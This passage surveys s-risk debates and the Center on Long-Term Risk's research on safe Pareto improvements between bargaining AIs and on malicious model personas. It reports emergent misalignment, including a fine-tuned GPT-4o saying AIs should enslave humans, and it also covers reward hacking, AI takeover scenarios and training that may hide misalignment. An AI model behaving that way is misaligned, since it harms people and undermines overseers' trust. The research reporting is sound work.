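MacAskill put the chance that this century brings a point of no return for all Earth-originating intelligence at roughly 1–5%. He thought it considerably more likely that this century would lock in particular values or institutions, for example because AI enforced them or made rulers immortal. He also argued that improving the future would attract far less outside support, so extra effort could matter more. As evidence that people already care about survival, he cited the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value preventing one death. At that value, cutting the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion for a population of about 340 million. Tremlett doubted that a figure designed for much smaller trade-offs could support this calculation.

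Mogensen worried that the effects of efforts to change values would fade over time, whereas extinction is permanent. His gut reaction was that extinction this century was at least as likely as lock-in. This disagreement also matters for s-risks, because work to prevent them has a lasting effect only if it changes something that persists.

Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, disagreed with the statement at 36% on the scale. John expected a spacefaring civilisation to achieve only 0.0001% of all possible value, because it would spend its energy on things people happen to like. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of putting 1% of the universe to ideal use would then be worth 0.01% of all possible value, 100 times as much as ensuring survival.

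John's other example assumed a 90% chance of extinction and a best future 1,000 times as good as the default. If the default is worth 1, the expected value starts at 0.1. Preventing extinction raises it to 1, a tenfold increase. Securing the best future if we survive raises it to 100, a thousandfold increase. John mistakenly gave this as a hundredfold increase, which understated John's case. But both examples rest on guesses about how good the best future could be.

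John gave s-risks lower priority because our descendants would probably use very little of their energy in ways that caused suffering, whether by accident or on purpose. John was less sure about extreme cases, since maximising suffering seemed awful while maximising pleasure seemed unexciting. That doubt matters because a small share can still be vast, as in Gloor's 99% future. In practice, John spent more on reducing extinction risk, partly to avoid dying young.

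Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, thought that creating happy people does them no good, but that we should make things go well for people who will exist anyway. On this view, preventing extinction would benefit the billions alive today, while improving the future could help far more people. Mogensen answered with four imaginary outcomes. Each number is a person's welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

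| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Cam | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Dee | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare. C and D contain the same people, and Mogensen ranked D higher for its greater total welfare. Both totals are actually 9, but the argument also works if C and D are equally good. If B is better than A, then D must also be better than A. But D only adds Cam, a happy person, to A, and St Jules thinks this is no improvement. St Jules would therefore have to deny that B is better than A, even though B replaces a life not worth living with two good ones.

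St Jules found the example quite compelling as an argument against a single ranking of outcomes, but didn't think ethics needed one. Gloor replied that C and D could be ranked only if the people in them already existed. Someone who gives suffering extra weight can reply more simply that D is worse than C because only D contains a life not worth living. The argument is therefore a problem for people who are neutral about creating happy lives and otherwise add up welfare, but not for every suffering-focused view.

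Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, thought it was too early to discuss these questions. Colbourn put the chance of superintelligence within five years at over 70%, and the chance that it would kill everyone at about 90%. Colbourn doubted that AI successors would have moral value, while MacAskill was at least 80% confident that an AI takeover would leave many conscious AIs. If MacAskill is right, a takeover could itself lead to an s-risk, because those AIs might suffer.

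### Pessimism in the open

Some voters made the argument that EAF had asked authors to play down. John Salter wrote in Tremlett's thread that the far future seemed bad on average, so reducing extinction risk only made things worse. Colbourn asked why, on that view, one shouldn't try to increase the risk. Salter answered that this would be hard without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. St Jules added that someone could still follow such rules while trying to persuade others to stop working on extinction risk.

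When another voter admitted to having no idea how to vote, DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer from an impartial altruistic perspective. Another user thought reducing existential risk was probably harmful, but also doubted that anyone could reliably improve the future, citing posts by CLR researchers.

Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction, or a lack of positive value* had appeared in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* about a week earlier. Knutsson argued that measures to prevent extinction should also reduce s-risks and personal disasters, or at least not increase them. This is stricter than Gloor's compromise, which accepts work on extinction in return for some effort on s-risks. Taken literally, Knutsson's rule could exclude many measures to prevent extinction, because almost anything that keeps humanity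 alive also makes space colonisation more likely.

Another Forum user complained that holding such a debate in public was strange and possibly counterproductive. The user argued that few projects clearly fell on one side of the question, and that weighing extinction against other losses could make effective altruists look out of touch with almost everyone else trying to do good. They thought it would be better to win broad support for preventing existential risks of all kinds.

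Tremlett replied that the event was for people already in the movement and was meant to make them examine their assumptions. Tremlett also argued that the question could affect which part of AI safety someone chose to work on or fund, and that hostile journalists could find damaging material on the Forum with or without a debate week. The critic, who had advised wealthy donors outside the movement, still thought the Forum was sending the wrong signal about its priorities. Neither raised EAF's main fear from 2019, that a reader might act violently on a pessimistic conclusion.

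### Why longtermists now focus less on extinction

In May 2026, Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* described a shift in longtermists' focus towards risks that would leave humanity alive, especially extreme concentration of power. Hutchinson suggested that the shift might be justified because AI alignment looks more promising than many people expected, AI has advanced gradually enough for people to try to seize control of it, and the US government seems less able to restrain them. Hutchinson also suspected social causes, such as the wider public appeal of opposing concentrated power, and was unsure how far to change priorities.

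MacAskill replied that AI takeover usually wouldn't mean extinction. Sustaining humanity would take a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so humans could survive even if only a few AIs cared slightly about keeping them. MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one would meaningfully change its long-term value. With those figures, the second kind of event would matter as much as the first if it changed the future's value by 2% on average. MacAskill accepted that the difficulty of predicting long-term effects weakens this comparison.

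MacAskill had also surveyed 16 people at a meeting on existential security that February. They ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth out of nine. S-risks weren't a separate option, although AI welfare was, and it came seventh. The sample was probably unrepresentative.

Matthew Rendall suggested that more attention to s-risks and wild-animal suffering might have made longtermists less sure that survival is desirable. Hutchinson agreed that s-risks could be a reason to care less about extinction, but doubted that they explained the change. Hutchinson's reasons were that longtermists had discussed s-risks for years, and that the strongest arguments for worrying about them seemed to concern AI alignment rather than humans holding power. This reasoning leaves out the danger of a cruel ruler using AI to stay in power, which is one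 of the main routes to an s-risk. Work against concentrated power may therefore reduce s-risks even if the people doing it have other reasons.

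## CLR's research on AI conflict and malicious AI personas

In its early research, CLR studied which futures would contain the most suffering and how they might come about. Gloor later described a drawback of this approach. Researchers had chosen to work on s-risks because of how bad they would be, before anyone knew how to prevent them. Preventing them also seemed to require forecasting a world that AI had already transformed.

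An AI agent keeps pursuing its goals as circumstances change, so people who shape the goals and decision-making of the first powerful AI systems might influence the distant future without predicting it in detail. Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda took this approach to cooperation and conflict between AI systems. When a reader asked whether concern about s-risks led to different technical goals, Clifton replied that it changed which problems to prioritize. Clifton had also tried to choose problems that matter to people with other priorities.

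### Why commitments can help or harm

Advanced AIs may be able to make promises that humans can't. For example, an AI could hand a negotiation to a subagent that must follow instructions the other side can inspect. This would help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other player has submitted the same program and betrays otherwise. Two players who submit this program will both cooperate, and neither risks being exploited by a player who submits a different one.

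The same ability can also cause a disaster. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Checking the other side's commitment takes time, so both may lock in their demands before either learns what the other has done. The demands then total 120%, and neither successor can back down. Each AI could have added a clause withdrawing its demand in such a case, but might leave it out for fear that the other would exploit it by demanding more.

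Suppose, using invented payoffs, that the resource is worth 100 to each AI. Each has an even chance of winning a war, but fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 80, so each can expect 50 − 80 = −30. They could instead agree in advance to simulate any war and honour the result. If building and checking the simulation reduces each side's payoff by 20, each can expect 50 − 20 = 30.

| Demands | Payoffs with a real war | Payoffs with a simulated war |
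|---|---|---|
| Both demand 60% | −30 each | 30 each |
| One demands 60%, the other accepts 40% | 60 and 40 | 60 and 40 |
| Both accept an even split | 50 each | 50 each |

The agreement is worth 60 to each AI if their demands clash, and it changes nothing if they don't. Neither AI has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair division.

### Safe Pareto improvements, surrogate goals and renegotiation

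The simulated war is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if its winner is always the side that would have won the real war. A change to the agents' strategies is an SPI if every agent does at least as well with it as without it, whichever of the strategies being considered they would otherwise have used. It is "safe" because the agents don't need to know in advance how they will bargain.

The idea began with surrogate goals, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) gave a more general and formal account, in which players leave the bargaining to representatives and can change the representatives' instructions.

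A surrogate goal gives threats a less harmful target. Suppose an opponent might spend money to hurt people an AI cares about. The AI's owner could make it care just as much about stopping the opponent from burning that money. The opponent can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If bargaining fails, the opponent burns the money instead of hurting anyone.

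The opponent also needs a reason to switch threats, so DiGiovanni proposes that the AI concede as often to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would be slightly worse for the opponent to carry out. If hurting people would reduce the opponent's payoff by 11 and burning money would reduce it by 10, the opponent loses 1 less by choosing the surrogate threat whenever it has to follow through, but has almost no reason to change what it demands.

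Researchers have tried to build this behaviour into agents based on language models through prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and scaffolding (software that guides a model through a task). Fine-tuning and scaffolding produced the intended responses to threats more precisely than simple prompting, and scaffolding did best when the researchers also considered side effects on other behaviour. It is harder to convince a real opponent that the AI will respond this way.

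Renegotiation does not change the agents' goals. Each agent bargains as it otherwise would, but if the result is conflict and the other side is also willing to renegotiate, it proposes something less destructive. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but both then propose a struggle for control without doomsday devices. Such a struggle could still be terrible for everyone else, since an SPI only has to be no worse for the bargaining agents.

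### Would AIs need help to adopt SPIs?

A LessWrong reader asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work this out themselves. DiGiovanni agrees that they probably will, but thinks early AIs or their human overseers might first rule SPIs out by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because no human would be left to approve it. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. This precaution is easy to take, but the scenario is very specific, and nobody knows how common such mistakes would be.

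Another reader argued that clever agents could avoid disaster by refusing some unfair demands. Suppose an even split is fair, and both sides get nothing if one refuses the other's demand. An AI could accept a demand for 60% only 80% of the time. The demanding side would then get 48% on average, less than the 50% it would get by asking for an even split, so it would have no reason to ask for more.

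DiGiovanni replied that the other side may have committed itself earlier, when it expected a softer policy. This is a strong reply, because the two AIs in the 60% example get into trouble by committing before they know enough. A policy can't deter a demand that is already locked in, but it can still limit the damage if the AI following it gives way most of the time, so the two approaches could work together.

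### Could cheaper conflict lead to higher demands?

People with fire insurance may take less care to prevent fires, and an AI that expects a harmless war may bargain harder. The payoffs above show how large this effect could be. Suppose each AI either demands 60% or bargains modestly, which means accepting 40% from an AI that demands 60% and splitting evenly with a modest one. Let q be the probability that the other AI demands 60%, and C the payoff from conflict. Demanding 60% is better when

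60(1 − q) + Cq > 50(1 − q) + 40q.

With a real war, C is −30, and making the demand is worthwhile only if q is below 12.5%. With a simulated war, C is 30, and the threshold rises to 50%. If both AIs settled at these break-even probabilities, replacing real war with simulated war would make clashes 16 times as common and lower the average payoff from 48.75 to 45, leaving both AIs worse off. Someone who cares only about suffering might still prefer simulated war, as long as nothing in the simulation was sentient.

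The definition of an SPI allows this result because it compares outcomes while holding the original strategies fixed, and here those strategies have changed. DiGiovanni expects agents to join an SPI only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. One possible test is participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side hadn't joined. A stricter test is foreknowledge independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't join.

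An AI that demands 60% whether or not the other side joins a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) satisfies participation independence. It fails a stricter test, foreknowledge independence, if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other side would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter test is necessary. If it is, developers would have to watch many earlier decisions, because expecting an SPI could influence how they train an AI to bargain.

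Another safeguard is to limit the fallback's appeal. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues designed an SPI in which agents offer fallbacks that leave the other side no better off than if it had conceded everything. In the example above, where nobody demands more than 60%, an AI that concedes gets 40. It would get only 30 from the simulated war, so an AI facing a demand for 60% would still rather concede. If the simulated war involved no loss, it would get 50, and demanding 60% would be the better choice whatever the other AI did.

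### The gap in the formal argument

Oesterheld has pointed out that the original proof about SPIs doesn't show that a self-interested player would choose one. The proof compares representatives who play the real game with representatives who play a modified one, and shows that everyone does at least as well in the modified game. But the players could have given their representatives many other instructions. An SPI might beat the default and still be worse for one player than, say, telling its representative to be more aggressive.

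In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to close this gap with renegotiation, which can be added to any original strategy. They found conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part and no agent would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. The agents must choose their commitments independently and be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. They must also believe that opponents who reject the SPI won't bargain harder against those who accept it.

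These conditions are demanding, and the current version has a flaw. Lukas Finnveden, who commented on the research, noticed that it offers a fallback even to opponents who bargain more aggressively, which encourages exploitation. DiGiovanni thinks making the offer conditional would solve the problem but hasn't confirmed the formal argument.

Timing can also undermine an agreement. One commenter imagined bandits who switch from real guns to toy guns because travellers have promised to treat both alike. The travellers now have a reason to resist more often, since toy guns can't hurt them. Bandits who foresee this will keep their real guns. If each side thinks it can commit first, the bandits bring real guns, the travellers resist, and people get shot. Oesterheld suggested adopting surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands already cares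 about the new threats.

Agents may also fail to find an SPI, or insist on different ones, which would recreate the original bargaining problem. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies how hard it is to determine whether an SPI exists when agents can make verifiable commitments. It gives efficient methods for some cases and shows that others are computationally hard. In one setting, agents play a token game and commit to treating its result as the outcome of the real dispute.

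### Testing current models

CLR wants to know whether today's language models would give advice or make commitments that rule out SPIs. DiGiovanni plans to look for models that endorse such commitments, misunderstand what an SPI is, or make a high-stakes decision without investigating alternatives when they have the time and tools to do so. The plan is to start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between models that delegate to subagents.

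Refusing an SPI can be reasonable, because the other side may be trying to exploit it. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) therefore gives rough criteria for failures that are clearly bad, along with a workflow and next steps that build on early trials. DiGiovanni's impression in April was that models reasoned poorly about SPIs even with plenty of background material. That impression doesn't measure how often models endorse harmful commitments, and it may already be out of date.

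DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts and is unsure how much they would reveal about future systems. If the tests prove uninformative, CLR will put more effort into theory and into preparing AI assistants to do SPI research. When CLR announced a training programme in 2026, it estimated that the total effort on SPIs was equivalent to only about 2.5 full-time workers.

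### Malicious personas

An AI that enjoys causing suffering would be dangerous even if it never had to bargain. CLR's empirical work used to focus on measuring traits that could make conflict worse. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* instead covers how traits such as sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness arise and how to steer models away from them. CLR chose the topic partly because no single path to an s-risk looks especially likely, and understanding malicious traits could help in many scenarios.

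Language models learn from text in which certain traits tend to occur together. CLR hypothesizes that training then selects and combines these bundles of traits, or personas, to form the assistant that users meet. If developers reward one trait, the model may also display others from the same bundle. CLR thinks this is a better description of models trained to follow instructions than of models trained by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers.

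The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave much more widely. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

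A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters. When users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, the model didn't become broadly misaligned. This fits the persona hypothesis, because secretly giving flawed code to someone who wants working code reflects badly on the author, while writing it for a class doesn't.

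The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) contributed to later work that found the same effect after training on examples of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task properly. Another case study found it even though the training examples contained no misaligned behaviour, so filtering out obviously bad examples may not be enough. CLR has also studied whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful, but it hadn't published that work by its 2025 review.

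### Inoculation prompting

CLR led work on a remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then remove it before using the model. In a simple demonstration from 2025, they trained a model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Once they removed the instruction, the model answered in capitals but in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

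The same method reduced emergent misalignment. An instruction describing the assistant as malicious made the bad examples less surprising, and the model generalised less from them. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthropic found inoculation effective against reward hacking and the emergent misalignment that follows from it. This is useful because developers can't always build training tasks that are impossible to cheat on, though they need to know roughly which trait to name in the instruction.

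The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of publications for the first half of 2026 includes *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Conditionalization means that a model ties what it has learned to the prompt it saw in training. A bad trait may then seem to vanish only because the test uses a different prompt, and it could return when a user writes something similar to the training prompt. Another publication, *Inoculation Adapters Improve Upon Inoculation Prompting*, reports a better method that uses adapters, small sets of weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove.

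These publications were about how to make a model learn some traits from its training data without learning others. CLR has since decided to focus on malevolent personas. This brings the research closer to s-risks, since many forms of misalignment have little to do with cruelty. For example, a model with the goal of ruling over people is dangerous, but its goals needn't include making them suffer.

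Malicious text is still weak evidence about what a powerful AI would do. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave acceptable answers most of the time, and a cruel answer to a single question doesn't show that a model has a lasting aim or would make sacrifices to pursue it. An s-risk from malice would require both, along with enormous power. The experiments do show that developers can produce malicious behaviour without intending to, which makes it more plausible that someone could create such an AI by accident. Experiments would be more informative if they used long tasks in which agents could harm others at a loss to themselves and with no reward for doing so.

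In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, CLR argues that preventing malicious personas probably reduces both existential risk and s-risks. The benefit could be large even if alignment fails, because an AI that is indifferent to humans is much less likely to torture them than one that hates them.

### Can anyone reduce s-risks on purpose?

In 2023, Gloor asked alignment researchers to look for ways to reduce s-risks. Gloor thought that s-risk specialists often knew too little about how AI systems work and how developers train them, and that alignment researchers were better placed to notice practical opportunities. Gloor's suggestions included preventing malevolent instincts, discouraging early AI systems from modelling distant superintelligences, and designing an AI's goals so that a small error couldn't lead to an outcome worse than extinction.

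Gloor also argued that alignment research alone wouldn't accomplish this. It can make near misses more common, and companies would try to align their systems even if altruistic researchers stopped. The effect of one more alignment researcher on s-risks is therefore hard to determine and probably smaller than the effect of working on s-risks directly. Someone who expects alignment to fail can still try to make the resulting AI less spiteful or less inclined to make threats.

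This is a reasonable case for looking for interventions, but it doesn't show that anyone has found an effective one. Gloor conceded that it might be too early to know what transformative AI would look like. The LessWrong reader who asked why AIs wouldn't work out SPIs for themselves also thought DiGiovanni's agenda was too far from the central problems of alignment, which already had too few researchers. DiGiovanni replied that the agenda was for people who already shared CLR's priorities. That is fair, but it leaves CLR with few arguments to persuade a funder who is undecided between SPIs and other safety work.

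CLR worries that its own interventions could make matters worse. Training models to be wary of hasty commitments might make them delay commitments that SPIs depend on, including surrogate goals that may work only if they are adopted first. DiGiovanni therefore prefers to correct narrow errors in reasoning rather than change how models bargain in general. DiGiovanni also plans to keep a benchmark of SPI reasoning inside CLR for now, because AI companies could use it to improve their models' conceptual reasoning more broadly.

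Persona research carries a similar danger. CLR notes that telling a model to be strictly aligned can backfire if training then rewards its inevitable mistakes, and that naive alignment training might only make misalignment harder to detect. CLR is developing tools for judging which interventions would still help if some of its assumptions were wrong, and is trying to identify the conditions under which AI companies could safely use its work on personas and SPIs.
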